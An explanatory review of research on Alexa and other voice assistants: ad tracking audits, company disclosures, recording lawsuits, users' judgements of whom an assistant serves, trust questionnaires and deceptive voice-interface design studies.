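*Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem* (Iqbal, Bahrami and colleagues, 2023) examines whether what people do with Alexa affects the ads they get elsewhere. The researchers had no access to Amazon's computers, so they controlled what Alexa heard and watched how advertisers behaved.

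The researchers invented nine customers, or personas, each with a single interest, such as fashion, dating or pets. Each persona had its own Echo, Amazon account, browser profile and IP address. The researchers installed the 50 most-reviewed skills in each persona's category, 450 in all, and had a synthetic voice read out the sample commands that the skills' developers suggest. A tenth persona, the control, had an Echo and an Amazon account but no skills, and its Echo received no voice commands.

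The researchers then used a small computer as the router to log every internet address that the Echos contacted. Meanwhile, a program visited popular websites in each persona's browser, which was still logged in to Amazon, and saved the ads and advertisers' bids for the ad space. Outsiders can see these bids because of header bidding, a system in which the bids pass through the visitor's own browser. The program made six rounds of visits after the researchers installed the skills and 25 more after the personas used them.

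Advertisers tend to bid more for people whose interests they know. All ten browsers visited the same sites at the same time from the same area, so if advertisers consistently offered more for the pet lover than for the control, information about the pet lover's Echo use had probably reached someone in the auction. After installation alone, there was no discernible difference. After the personas had talked to their skills, the bids looked like this:

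| Persona | Median bid, as a multiple of the control's | Mean bid, as a multiple of the control's | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets & Animals | 5.2 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Religion & Spirituality | 4.0 | 2.1 | Yes |
| Connected Car | 3.3 | 1.7 | Yes |
| Dating | 3.3 | 1.3 | Yes |
| Navigation & Trip Planners | 3.3 | 1.7 | Yes |
| Fashion & Style | 3.0 | 2.6 | Yes |
| Smart Home | 2.4 | 1.4 | No |
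| Wine & Beverages | 2.2 | 2.0 | No |
| Health & Fitness | 1.9 | 2.0 | No |

The audit's best-known figure is that advertisers bid up to 30 times more. It compares the highest bids for the Health & Fitness persona with the control's average bid, so a few unusually high bidders could have produced it. Health & Fitness is also one of the three personas whose bids did not differ significantly from the control's overall. A much fairer summary is that advertisers bid two to five times the control's median.

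### What the bids can and cannot show

Because the Echos encrypted their traffic, the researchers could see where data went but not what it contained. Nearly all the data went to Amazon. Of the 450 skills, 446 contacted Amazon, 31 contacted third parties and two contacted their own developers. Some of the third parties, such as Podtrac and Megaphone, specialise in audio advertising and tracking. Six skills contacted such services even though Amazon's rules barred them from playing ads and they played none. The researchers couldn't tell why these skills contacted the services.

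The bids therefore suggest that somebody used the Echo data, but they don't show who used it or which data they used. Amazon is the most likely source, because the Navigation & Trip Planners persona's skills contacted only Amazon and the persona's bids still rose significantly.

The researchers found more direct evidence by asking Amazon for the data it held on each persona. Amazon had marked the fashion persona as interested in fashion, beauty and video entertainment, and the health persona as interested in electronics and DIY tools, which have little obvious connection to fitness skills. It returned no interests for the other personas except Smart Home. Five of the six personas with significantly higher bids had no listed interests, so either Amazon's files were incomplete or the bids rose by some route that the files don't record.

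The ads themselves provided a little more evidence. The researchers received 20,210 ads and checked by hand the 334 that came from Amazon or the makers of the installed skills. An Amazon ad for a dehumidifier appeared seven times, only to the health persona, which had a skill for reporting air quality. None of the skill makers' ads appeared only to the persona that had their skill.

The researchers also looked for cookie syncing, in which two companies match the identifiers they have given to the same browser so that each can recognise the other's visitor. They found that 41 outside companies synced their cookies with Amazon, and that those companies synced with 247 others. Personal data could travel through this network, but these counts don't show that any Alexa data did, and the researchers also found Amazon syncing cookies in older web data collected by others. The 41 partners bid more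 than other advertisers on most personas, but their mean bid was also about three times that of other advertisers on the control, for which there was no Alexa data to share. The higher bids therefore may not mean that Amazon had given these partners information.

Another weakness is that the audit used only one account per interest and one control account. If the control happened to look unattractive to advertisers, all nine personas would seem valuable by comparison. This is unlikely because bids for the personas and the control matched before anyone spoke to the assistant, but repeating the audit with several controls would have been more convincing.

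The audit's findings about disclosure need less inference. Only 214 of the 450 skills linked to a privacy policy, and only 188 of those links worked. Of the 188 policies, 129 mentioned neither Alexa nor Amazon, mostly because the developer used one general policy for all its products. A user who read one of these policies would learn nothing about what happens to a voice request. Disclosure seems to be worse among ChatGPT's add-ons. *Tracking Conversations* (2026), a study of 20 chatbots, cites earlier audits in which only 5.8% of the outside services connected to custom versions of ChatGPT disclosed their data collection in a privacy policy.

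### Amazon's reply and its new wording

Iqbal and colleagues released an early version of their paper in April 2022, and journalists asked Amazon about it. Amazon spokesperson Lauren Raemhild called its conclusions inaccurate inferences and speculation, and said that Amazon was "not in the business of selling our customers' personal information", Riddick reported for Digital Trends. Raemhild also confirmed part of what the researchers had inferred. According to the statement quoted by 9to5Mac, if someone asks Alexa to order paper towels or play a song, the record of that purchase or song may inform ads on Amazon and on other sites where Amazon places them.

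Amazon's denial and its admission can both be true, because it can use a customer's records to target ads for an advertiser without handing the records over. That is how it usually describes its business. But the admission covered purchases and songs, while the personas in the audit had mostly tried out skills. IAPP's *Class-action lawsuit alleges Amazon's Alexa uses voice commands to send targeted ads* (2022) reports that a class-action lawsuit that June accused Amazon of using voice commands for targeted ads, relying on the audit. Amazon again confirmed that it used customers' commands to select ads, and it questioned the audit's accuracy.

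During the research, neither Amazon's privacy notice nor its Alexa pages mentioned using Alexa interactions to target ads. Iqbal and colleagues record that Amazon disclosed this use in its Alexa Privacy Hub and FAQ after the early version of the research came out. By May 2026, the FAQ gave two examples: someone who asks Alexa to order paper towels might see or hear ads for cleaning products, and someone who asks for recipe ideas might see or hear ads for cooking utensils.

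Few people asking about recipes will ever see this, since it is the fifteenth question on a help page.

### A later audit that asked for the labels

In *Echoes of Privacy*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Dubois and colleagues (2024) trained new accounts with recorded questions. They then looked up the labels the companies had attached to those accounts, using Google's ad settings page and formal data requests to Amazon and Apple, instead of guessing from ads. Over 20 months, they ran 1,171 experiments with 24,530 spoken and typed queries on Google Assistant, Alexa and Siri.

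Amazon attached no interest labels to accounts used only to ask Alexa general questions. When accounts were used to give commands, such as adding a toy to a shopping list, the expected label appeared every time, after about eight days on average. The team found no labels from Siri, although Apple's privacy policy would have allowed them.

Google assigned demographic labels to accounts before anyone had spoken to the assistant. Within a week, it had labelled 195 of 200 unused accounts as homeowners without children. It later correctly relabelled 80% of the accounts used to ask a renter's questions aloud and 70% of those used to ask a married person's, but it never applied the parent label to accounts used to ask a parent's. The changes took 18 days on average, compared with about two days when the researchers typed the same questions into a browser, so someone who checked their labels the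 day after talking to the assistant would wrongly conclude that the questions had no effect.

Switching off ad personalisation worked on both Google and Amazon. Google's labels disappeared and had not returned four weeks after the researchers switched personalisation back on, and Amazon's ads became generic. Both companies deserve credit for this, and Google also deserves credit for letting users correct individual labels, which Amazon doesn't.

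These results are a minimum because they cover only what the companies disclosed. They also seem inconsistent with Amazon's current help page, which gives a request for recipe ideas as an example of something that can lead to ads. Such a request is a general question, the type that produced no labels in 2024. Amazon may have started using more of what people say, or it may choose such ads without attaching a lasting label.

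The experiments ended before Alexa+ launched, and nobody seems to have published a comparable audit of it. The closest recent work, *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), examined the traffic of 25 chatbot platforms and found that more than 70% of the data sent to trackers went to four companies, including Microsoft, ByteDance and Meta. When chat titles or users' own words leaked, they went mainly to Google and Meta. People can also type to Alexa+ on a website, so researchers should run the same test there.

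### What changed with Alexa+

Until Amazon withdrew it on 28 March 2025, a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" let owners of three Echo models have their speech processed on the device. In an email to users, quoted by the Seattle television station KIRO 7, Amazon explained that new generative AI features "rely on the processing power of Amazon's secure cloud" and added that fewer than 0.03% of users had chosen the setting. Amazon moved those users to "Don't save recordings" (The Washington Times, 2025), so their audio now goes to Amazon, which deletes it after handling the request.

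This change mattered less for advertising than the headlines suggested. Even under the old setting, Amazon received a text transcript of each command, according to TWiT's *Amazon Quietly Ending Voice Recording Privacy Feature on Select Echo Devices*, and a transcript is enough to learn that someone wants a pregnancy test. Users of that setting can no longer keep their voice audio at home and now have to trust Amazon to delete it.

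A less noticed change is that Alexa+ may give skill developers more information about users. In the 2023 audit, developers had little to work with because Amazon stood between them and the user. Amazon may now pass them "relevant information" from a customer's other dealings with it. In Amazon's example, when a person asks a music skill for a holiday playlist, Alexa tells the skill about earlier conversations on snorkelling gear and beach destinations. Amazon says this is for personalisation, and it may well improve the playlist, but it also tells the music company about a holiday when the person only asked for music. If a request doesn't name a skill, Amazon may also send its content to several skills to find which can answer best. Developers don't get the recordings.

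Users can refuse interest-based ads from Amazon on Alexa. This doesn't cover ads in Amazon Music or on Fire TV, even when users control either one with Alexa, and these are two of the places where they are most likely to see or hear ads. A separate setting tells skill developers not to use a customer's advertising identifier for targeting. Developers still receive the identifier for purposes such as detecting fraud, and Amazon relies on them to respect the customer's choice. Amazon's *Alexa Terms of Use* advise anyone worried about sensitive information not to share it with Alexa.

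### Meta's use of conversations

Amazon's use of Alexa data became known largely through outside research, whereas Meta announced its own plan. Meta began notifying people on 7 October 2025, ten weeks before their conversations with Meta AI started to affect the ads and posts they see (Meta, 2025). According to a company statement quoted by the marketing news site PPC Land, the change applies whether the conversation is "a voice chat or a text exchange".

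Open Terms Archive tracks changes in companies' terms. Its *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* lists the data involved: prompts, the assistant's responses, the actions people request, their feedback, and what others tell the assistant about a user. A person who has never spoken to Meta AI could therefore appear in its data because a friend asked it for advice about them.

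Meta says the change will make recommendations more relevant, and points to its ad preferences and feed controls, which let people adjust which ads they see. It also promised not to use conversations about subjects such as religion, health or politics for ads. But at launch it offered no way to use the assistant while keeping all conversations out of the ad system. Meta told users about the change in advance, through notices in its apps and by email, so its aim is less hidden than Amazon's was in 2022.

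### Lawsuits over recordings

The most important US government case about voice recordings concerned data retention, not advertising. In 2023 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that Amazon kept children's Alexa recordings indefinitely unless a parent objected, and that it failed to delete the transcripts from all its databases even when parents asked. According to the FTC, Amazon benefited because the recordings helped train Alexa to understand children, who speak differently from adults.

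A federal court entered an agreed order that year. It required Amazon to pay $25 million and delete children's profiles left unused for 18 months, unless a parent wanted them kept, according to the Justice Department's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*. The order also forbids Amazon to misrepresent how it keeps and deletes voice data. Amazon disputed the claims and denied breaking the law. It said it had discussed its approach with the FTC before launching the children's service and shows no interest-based ads there. Because the case settled, no court ruled on the allegations.

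Private lawsuits against Apple and Google alleged a link with advertising. Both concerned accidental activation, when an assistant mistakes some other sound for its wake word and starts recording. In the Apple case, two users said they had seen ads for Air Jordan shoes and Olive Garden restaurants after talking about them near their devices. Apple agreed to pay $95 million in a settlement made public in January 2025. It denied wrongdoing and said it had never used Siri data to build marketing profiles or sold it to anyone. Google agreed in January 2026 to pay $68 million over similar claims about Google Assistant, and also denied wrongdoing.

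Neither settlement is evidence that accidental recordings led to ads. Companies often pay to avoid a trial, and someone who talks about a popular shoe will eventually see an ad for it anyway. Apple's denial fits what Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found, since months of questions to Siri produced no labels. They did find that Google labelled people by what they asked its assistant, but those questions were asked on purpose, after the wake word. The experiment did not test what happens to conversations the assistant was never meant to hear.

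## How users judge whom an assistant serves

The two Siri users in the Apple case talked about some shoes, later saw an ad for them, and drew a conclusion about Apple. Their conclusion may well be wrong, but most people have to reason in roughly this way because they can't see a provider's ranking rules or its contracts with advertisers. They judge by the company's name, the price of what the assistant suggests, how its earlier suggestions turned out, an ad that appears at a suspicious moment, and how the assistant describes itself and how the company markets it.

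### "How does she decide?"

People express doubts about an assistant's motives most plainly when they talk about buying things. Rzepka, Berger and Hess (2020), in *Why Another Customer Channel?*, interviewed 30 Alexa users between November 2018 and February 2019 about shopping by voice. Only five had tried it, and three of those had stopped, so the researchers showed a video of how ordering works. They asked about advantages and disadvantages in general, then about specific factors from earlier research, including convenience, privacy and trust.

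Distrust counted against voice shopping, though the researchers had expected trust to count in its favour because earlier studies suggested that people warm to a machine that talks. One interviewee doubted that Amazon would want to choose well for its customers, and thought it would rather sell "products that bring the highest profits – thus the most expensive ones".

Shoppers who treat a high price as a warning sign are using persuasion knowledge, and they are partly right. Amazon does have an interest in what people buy, but its most profitable product isn't necessarily the most expensive. A cheap battery of its own brand may earn it more than a more expensive one from another company. These shoppers will be on guard against the expensive battery and relax when Alexa offers the cheap one.

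Other interviewees had no theory. One found Alexa's choices "random". Another wondered whether it picks the best product and asked, "how does she decide?" Rzepka and colleagues call this problem *limited transparency* and count it among the drawbacks of voice shopping, along with lack of trust, limited control and immature technology. It deserves some extra weight because interviewees raised it themselves, whereas the researchers asked them about trust.

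Rzepka and colleagues define transparency as understanding a system's inner workings, its underlying motives and whatever else drives its behaviour. Yet most of the complaints they classified under transparency were about missing product information: no pictures, few details, no independent reviews and no way to compare products. They classified doubts about Amazon's motives under lack of trust instead. A screen, such as the Echo Show's, would solve much of the information problem but do little to resolve doubts about motives, because a buyer can read every review of a sponsored camera without learning why Alexa showed it.

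The interviewee who found Alexa's choices random also saw an advantage in "entrusting Alexa to make the choice for me". The two views can be reconciled, because handing over a decision saves the effort of following how it is made. Someone buying bin bags may accept not knowing how the choice was made in return for that saving.

Participants rarely mentioned ads that seemed to follow a conversation. One man felt uneasy about the ads on his phone after he had talked about a subject, but this didn't deter him from using Alexa. The others saw no more risk to their privacy in voice shopping than in ordinary online shopping. Suspicious ads are poor evidence of an assistant's purpose. Some are coincidences, and a company can use what it hears without showing one, as the higher bids in the audit by Iqbal and colleagues suggest.

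Twenty-six of the 30 interviewees were in their twenties, and nearly half were students. The interviews are good evidence that some people have these doubts, but we can't use them to estimate how many do.

### The company's name

A familiar brand is the easiest cue to use because it requires no knowledge of the product. Seymour and Van Kleek measured how closely trust in an assistant correlates with trust in its maker. They surveyed 500 British owners of voice assistants, 328 of whom had Alexa, and asked them to rate their agreement with statements on a seven-point scale. Some statements were about trust in the assistant or how human it seemed, and others were adapted for assistants from a model of how relationships between people develop ("I'd like to get to know Alexa better"). They also asked owners how much they trusted the company.

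They report the results as correlations, where 0 means that two things are unrelated and 1 means that they rise and fall exactly together.

| | Trust in the assistant | Closeness to the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in Amazon (Alexa owners) | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Trust in Google (Google Assistant owners) | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Trust in the assistant (Alexa owners) | – | 0.58 |

People who trust Amazon tend to trust Alexa, but the two measures of trust share only about 23% of their variation (the square of their correlation). Many people could therefore think well of one and badly of the other.

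Seymour and Van Kleek argue that it would make little sense to trust Alexa while distrusting Amazon, because whatever Alexa hears goes to Amazon. By contrast, they say, someone can reasonably trust one police officer without trusting the police as an institution. Their argument about Alexa seems right for data but works less well for other kinds of trust, since a person can sensibly rely on Alexa to set a timer and still not want Amazon to choose products for them.

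The direction of influence is unclear. People who already trust Amazon may be more likely to buy its speaker, or a good experience with the speaker may improve their opinion of Amazon. The second explanation implies that long-standing owners should be more trusting than new ones, but the correlation between length of ownership and trust in Alexa was practically zero.

If owners gradually worked out from Alexa's suggestions whom it served, one would expect their trust to rise or fall over the years, but on average it didn't change. Some owners may have become more trusting and others less, leaving the average unchanged, and the most suspicious may have given their speakers away and so dropped out of any survey of owners. A simpler explanation is that the suggestions may teach people very little, as with the decent battery that happens to earn the provider more.

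Alexa owners in this survey mostly reported lukewarm relationships with it. On average, they gave 4.3 out of 7 to the statement that they and Alexa would get on if it were a person, and 1.9 to feeling guilty about asking too much of it. But owners who felt closer to Alexa trusted both it and Amazon more. The survey can't establish whether closeness causes trust. If it does, it is a bad reason to trust a recommendation, because liking Alexa gives users no information about how Amazon ranks products such as batteries.

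A brand is a reasonable cue to what a company has done before, but a weaker cue to a product whose maker is changing how it earns money, as Amazon has been doing with Alexa.

### A friend in the pocket

People also judge an assistant by how it presents itself. In *Listening to the Voices*, Mildner, Bartl and colleagues (2024) interviewed 27 people by video about ethical problems in chatbots and voice assistants. Eight researched such systems, nine worked on them as practitioners, and ten used them at least once a week. Half of these frequent users lived in South Africa and the rest in Mexico, Britain, Italy and Poland. The questions drew on research on deceptive design patterns, which are interface features that mislead or pressure people to a company's benefit, for example by hiding information or restricting their choices.

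People in all three groups worried about personal data. One researcher linked this worry to the reputation of the companies behind the devices. A practitioner compared using an assistant to "talking to a black hole", and another complained that users have to click through three or four menus to reach the privacy settings.

One frequent user said that having an assistant on the phone was like having "your friend walking with you in your pocket", but was not fully comfortable giving it personal details because it felt like giving them to a human. The assistant's friendly manner seems to have made it pleasant company while also reminding the user that somebody might be listening. Another frequent user blamed advertising for setting expectations too high, because everything runs smoothly in the commercials.

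None of the interviewees whom Mildner and colleagues quote mentions paid recommendations. The questions about deception and hidden information gave them an opening, but when they wondered whose side the assistant was on, they were thinking about their data. The researchers themselves did think of advertising. When they listed known deceptive patterns that might exploit people's trust in conversational systems, they included disguised ads. (Owens and colleagues put deceptive scenarios to users of voice systems directly, in a separate survey.)

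A friendly manner may also affect which kind of trust people feel. In *Voice-based personal assistant (VPA) trust*, Huang, Kim and Lennon (2024) separated trust in an assistant's competence from trust in its integrity. Trust in competence was associated with how useful, easy to use and enjoyable people found the assistant, and trust in integrity with how human and autonomous it seemed. The second link is worrying because a provider can make an assistant sound more human without becoming more honest.

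Huang and colleagues also found that people's intention to use an assistant depended on its competence and not on its integrity, though both made people more willing to recommend it. So a provider can't assume that customers who keep using its assistant believe it has good intentions. One of Mildner and colleagues' frequent users said of commercial assistants in general, "It is bad, but I don't see [an] alternative."

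Users can ask an assistant whom it works for, but the answer is weak evidence because the provider decides how the assistant should reply. An honest provider and a dishonest one could both have it say that it is there to help.

### The assistant people would like to have

Researchers can also learn what people think an assistant is for by letting them invent one. In *Eliciting and Analysing Users' Envisioned Dialogues with Perfect Voice Assistants*, Völkel, Buschek and colleagues (2021) asked 205 native speakers of British English to write both sides of conversations with a perfect voice assistant. Participants could ignore all technical limits. They wrote 1,835 conversations, covering eight everyday situations, such as finding film times, packing for Italy and failing to fall asleep, and then one of their own choosing.

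Participants could imagine any assistant they liked, and most didn't link theirs to a particular company, although the researchers give no figure for this. This is perhaps the most telling result about an assistant's purpose. Many participants invented a name, such as Lexi or Minerva, and they generally imagined an assistant with a good deal of knowledge and initiative.

Of the participants, 83.4% had their invented assistant propose, at least once, a next step that nobody had asked for, such as booking cinema tickets. In addition, 58.5% gave it knowledge of the user's habits or preferences, and 39.0% had it express opinions. So people don't necessarily object to unrequested suggestions. Alexa's "By the way" appears to do what most of these participants wanted, yet it annoys people. Bad timing must account for some of the annoyance, but commercial motives may also contribute, since an invented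 assistant has nothing to sell.

In one participant's story, the assistant searches every local supermarket for a deal on coffee. It reports that Morrisons is selling two jars for the price of one and offers to add them to the shopping list. This is simply good service in the story, but a customer using a real assistant would need to know whether Morrisons had paid for the recommendation.

Only 8.3% of participants let the assistant contradict the user. Völkel and colleagues later describe this group as allowing the assistant to nudge people to behave in a certain way, which somewhat overstates the result. The most common case was an assistant objecting that the music was too loud for the neighbours. The user gave in every time, but participants wrote the user's lines as well as the assistant's. People who accept an objection about noise might not accept pressure to buy something.

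The researchers were surprised that so many participants welcomed opinions from an assistant, because users in an earlier study had been suspicious of them. The researchers suggest that people may trust opinions more when no company is behind the assistant. That is plausible, but to test it they would have had to tell half the participants that Amazon had made their perfect assistant. The word "perfect" also rules out a conflict of interest almost by definition, and one participant made this explicit by imagining "a best friend who will never betray me".

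Users want something similar when the subject is politics. Greussing, Jonas and Taddicken (2025), in *Voice-Based Assistants as Intermediaries for Sociopolitical Issues*, surveyed 803 regular voice assistant users in Germany in August and September 2022. They asked people to imagine an assistant answering questions about climate change, the coronavirus pandemic or politics, and to rate the importance of various qualities drawn from a study of what audiences expect of journalists.

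| Quality | Average importance, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Neutral information, put in context | 5.3 |
| Naming the sources | 5.3 |
| Advice and practical help | 5.3 |
| Admitting what is unknown or uncertain | 5.2 |
| Conversation and topics to talk about | 4.4 |

Conversational quality, which providers advertise heavily, came last. The top four are almost level, partly because of a weakness in the method. Respondents could say they wanted neutrality without giving anything up for it, since nobody had to choose between an impartial assistant at $20 a month and a free one with ads.

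The results don't fully apply to shopping, either. A neutral answer about politics may set out several positions without choosing one, but someone who asks for the best lamp wants the assistant to choose. In shopping, impartiality means choosing according to what matters to the customer. The wish to hear sources named applies more readily, because "the maker paid for this suggestion" is also information about where an answer comes from.

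Greussing and colleagues grouped users by what they ask. The largest group, about a third of users, often asked the assistant for help with decisions, such as weighing the pros and cons of electric cars. They were also the most inclined to see the assistant as a person and attached the most importance to every quality in the table. So they have the most to lose if the assistant's advice isn't impartial. The researchers suspect that seeing the assistant as a person may make people less critical of what it tells them, and call for more research on this.

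### What researchers have worried about

Researchers, too, have paid much more attention to privacy than to commercial bias in what assistants say. *A Systematic Review of Ethical Concerns with Voice Assistants* (Seymour, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) analysed 117 papers after a search of four databases in late 2021. Privacy was the most common subject, followed by how people interact socially with assistants. Only one paper was mainly about conflicts of interest, although "conflict of interest" was among the search terms.

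*AI loyalty* (2020) concerns assistants that appear to act in the user's best interests but prioritize information and services that benefit the provider, for example on a shopping platform. This is very close to a hidden commercial agenda. The research that Seymour and colleagues gathered therefore described the problem clearly but included almost no data on it.

Their count of one paper in 117 is very low, though it probably understates the interest a little. They filed each paper under its main concern, so a paper filed under privacy could include remarks about a company's motives. Their search terms did not include "advertising", "shopping" or "trust". They also finished searching before Dash and colleagues published their test of Alexa's product choices and Iqbal and colleagues released their audit of ad targeting.

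The privacy papers in the review contain evidence about perceived purpose. Users in those studies widely doubted the honesty of the big companies, given their vested interests, and often didn't know when a device stored recordings or what the company did with them. They still used the devices. Some felt that they had nothing to hide or that the law would protect them, some felt that they couldn't escape the big technology companies, and some didn't believe that a company could store so much data.

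Users and researchers thus seem to agree that the provider's interests matter, and both seem to think first of data. It is hard to know how much of this agreement is real, because researchers who ask about privacy will get answers about it, and participants may have had other worries that nobody asked about. The participants were also a narrow group. Of the 85 papers that reported where their participants lived, 94% relied entirely or mostly on people in North America and Europe.

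In their discussion, Seymour and colleagues go further than the papers they counted, listing several ways in which manufacturers' interests come before users' needs. These include advertising and the lack of adjustments that would make assistants usable by more people but wouldn't be profitable. If an assistant misunderstands someone with a speech impairment because fixing the problem would cost more than it earned, the provider has also put its own interests first. Nothing is hidden in that case and no advertiser is involved, but that person may reach much the same conclusion about whom the assistant serves.

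### Measuring perceived purpose

Interviews let people describe their beliefs in their own words, but finding out how many people hold each belief requires a questionnaire. Most questionnaires on trust in machines are mainly about whether the machine works. The sample trust questions that Seymour and Van Kleek print are typical. They cover whether Alexa responds the same way under the same conditions and whether its information is as good as a professional's. Someone could agree with both and still believe that Alexa puts Amazon's interests first.

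A widely available exception is the one described by Körber (2017), in *Trust in Automation Questionnaire (TiA)*. It has 19 statements, which HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) lists in full. Two are about the people behind the machine:

- "The developers are trustworthy."
- "The developers take my well-being seriously."

The other 17 statements cover, among other things, whether the system works reliably, whether the user understands what it does, and whether the user knows similar systems. The two statements about developers are easy to overlook among them. Suppose two people answer on a scale from 1 to 5. The researcher first reverses the answers to negative statements, such as "A system malfunction is likely", so that a higher number always means more trust.

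| | Two statements on the developers | The other 17 statements | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 and 1 | 4 for all of them | 70 | 3.7 |
| Ben | 4 and 4 | 4 for eleven, 3 for six | 70 | 3.7 |

Anna thinks the assistant works well but that its developers don't care about her at all. Ben trusts the developers but finds the assistant slightly less reliable than she does. Their overall scores are identical. Suppose Anna used to give the developers a 4 as well, until she learned that some of the assistant's recommendations were paid. Her average would have fallen from 4.0 to 3.7, which a researcher might easily report as a slight dip in trust.

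Researchers could avoid this problem by reporting the answers about developers separately. Körber leaves open whether a total score means anything, so the questionnaire doesn't require one. But the separate score has a weakness too. Körber ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions that people tend to answer alike, and found no such group for the developers' intentions. Körber therefore says that future researchers should review whether to keep those two statements.

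The two statements about intentions are worth keeping for voice assistants. Two statements are very few for a factor analysis, and Körber studied automated driving, where a manufacturer has strong reasons to avoid crashes. Drivers may therefore have little cause to separate its intentions from its competence. But a shopping assistant's provider can be very competent and still want something different from what the customer wants.

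The statements would need rewording, though. "The developers" of an answer from Alexa could mean Amazon or the company that wrote the skill. A company may also take a customer's well-being seriously in most respects and still earn more from selling one lamp than another. According to HRI Scale Database, the final statements also don't capture the willingness to be vulnerable, which is how Körber, like Mayer and colleagues, defines trust.

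Older questionnaires have similar problems. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reprints two of them. One, by Jian, Bisantz and Drury, includes statements that the system "is deceptive" or behaves in an "underhanded manner", which come closer to describing a hidden agenda. People also rate whether they are suspicious of the system's "intents, actions, or outputs", but someone who thinks Alexa mishears things and someone who thinks Amazon has rigged the results could both agree with that, for different reasons. In the other questionnaire, by Muir and Moray, people rate how far they can count on the system to do its job. Their answer depends on what they take that job to be, since an assistant that always mentions its provider's own brand first is reliable if its job is to promote that brand.

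A better question for a shopping assistant might state the conflict directly: "If another product suited me better but earned the company less, this assistant would still recommend it." Researchers could ask it separately about the provider and about the makers of skills. They should also let people answer "I don't know", because several of Rzepka and colleagues' interviewees had no idea how Alexa chooses. A tick in the middle of the scale would wrongly suggest that such people trust the assistant moderately.

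### The limits of asking

Even well-chosen questions can only reveal what people have noticed or can work out. A customer who buys battery B because Alexa named it first will probably say, perhaps sincerely, that B seemed like a good battery. So if few people in a survey report commercial influence, the assistant may never steer anyone, or it may steer people without their noticing.

Questions can also create the beliefs they are meant to measure. Someone who has never thought about Amazon's profit margins may start to have doubts when an interviewer asks about trust. Those doubts would be real from then on, but they would not have affected earlier purchases.

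Users' stated doubts don't explain their behavior either. Twenty-five of the 30 people Rzepka and colleagues interviewed had never bought anything by voice. They may have distrusted Amazon, or they may have found it awkward to choose a product without seeing it. The researchers proposed a model in which perceived costs and benefits lead to the decision to shop by voice, but left testing it to later studies. Surveys of owners can also miss the people most suspicious of a company, who may never have bought its speaker.

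These findings also predate the ads that Alexa+ and ChatGPT now carry. Rzepka and colleagues' interviewees were talking about the Alexa of 2018 and 2019, and Greussing and colleagues' respondents about the assistants of 2022. People who have since heard a sponsored suggestion have a cue that the earlier participants lacked. They may have become more suspicious, or they may have got used to such suggestions, as many people have with sponsored results on a search page.

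OpenAI reported more recently that ads had not affected its measures of trust, but this is hard to interpret without knowing what it asked. If it asked whether ChatGPT gives accurate and useful answers, users had no reason to lower their scores, because OpenAI keeps ads separate from the answers. Anna would still have given ChatGPT a 4, and only a question about OpenAI's motives would have shown a change in what she thought of them.

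Surveys of users cannot show whether people are right about whom an assistant serves. To test whether people can tell when an assistant is steering them, a researcher has to know when it is doing so. That generally means building an assistant that steers some people and not others, then observing what each group chooses before asking them anything.

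## How speech and a human-like voice affect judgement of a recommendation

Spoken recommendations are harder to compare than a list on a laptop screen. Someone who asks a speaker for batteries has to remember the first option while listening to the second, and has no page of prices to return to afterwards. Speech also has no box or margin to separate an advertisement from advice, and the assistant's tone can make one battery sound like the sensible choice even if everything it says is true.

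For these reasons, a provider may be able to steer people more easily by voice than on a screen. Experiments support part of this idea and contradict another part.

### What a company can do with speech

Owens, Gunawan and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Deceptive Design Patterns in Voice Interfaces*, identified six properties of voice interfaces that can mislead people, whether or not the designer intends it. For each property, they wrote one scenario they considered deceptive and one they considered harmless. They had come across four of the six deceptive scenarios on real devices.

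People can usually use a voice service through an app or website too, and a company can make some tasks possible only there. The researchers found that a new user could join Amazon Prime by talking to an Echo Dot, but had to go to the website to cancel. A provider could similarly put information about paid suggestions only in an app, where it counts as available although the listener never hears it.

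Users also have trouble finding out what they can say to an assistant. A speaker doesn't display its options as a screen does, so they have to guess at commands. In one real-life scenario, a user asks which apps are on the speaker, and the assistant suggests some popular ones to try. Few people would stumble on a phrase that made an assistant leave out paid products, if one existed.

A spoken advertisement is harder to avoid than a banner, which people can look away from, because they and their guests have to mute the speaker or walk out of earshot to escape it. Skills, the assistant's voice apps, often share its voice, so listeners may also not know whom they are dealing with. One researcher asked an Echo Dot for an app by its name and its maker's name, and got a different app with a similar name.

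Users have to listen to speech in order, so they hear first whatever the assistant puts first. In one scenario, a user asks for a weather app and the assistant replies that it can give the forecast itself, so the user has to ask again. A provider with its own brand of batteries could respond the same way to a request for a rival's, and some customers would accept the provider's brand to avoid asking again.

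The sixth property is that a voice has volume, speed and tone. In the scenario, when a user wants to cancel a membership, the assistant lists the benefits at normal volume, then lowers its voice for the words that would cancel the membership. Owens and colleagues compare this to cookie banners that show the more private option in smaller, paler type.

### How users rated the deceptive scenarios

In May 2022, Owens and colleagues gave 93 American smart-speaker users three of these twelve scenarios each. For each scenario, participants read the user's lines aloud, played a recording of the assistant's reply and rated how problematic the exchange was.

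People called the deceptive scenarios problematic in 41% of ratings and unproblematic in 44%, and were neutral in the rest. They called the harmless ones problematic in only 8%. So they could tell the two kinds apart to some extent, but they usually did not call the deceptive ones problematic, though the results varied widely around the average.

| Deceptive scenario | Ratings of "problematic" or "very problematic" |
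|---|---|
| The user asks which apps they have, and the assistant suggests popular ones | 71% |
| The user asks for a weather app, and the assistant first offers its own forecast | 52% |
| The user asks to cancel a subscription, and the assistant sends them to a website | 39% |
| The assistant explains quietly how to cancel a membership | 38% |
| The user asks for one app and gets another with a similar name | 35% |
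| The assistant plays an unexplained sound, then offers to read out notifications | 8% |

Only 20 to 25 people rated each scenario, so a gap of ten percentage points is only two or three people. Still, participants seem to have objected most when the assistant plainly failed to do what they had asked. Getting the wrong app is also such a failure, but some participants didn't notice that the names differed, and one called it a typical interaction.

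The harmless version of the quiet cancellation used the same words at a steady volume. Nine of 24 people rated the quiet version problematic and six rated the steady one problematic, so the drop in volume itself bothered very few. One participant noticed that the "ad" part was louder. Another rated the scenario very unproblematic because they had understood what the assistant said.

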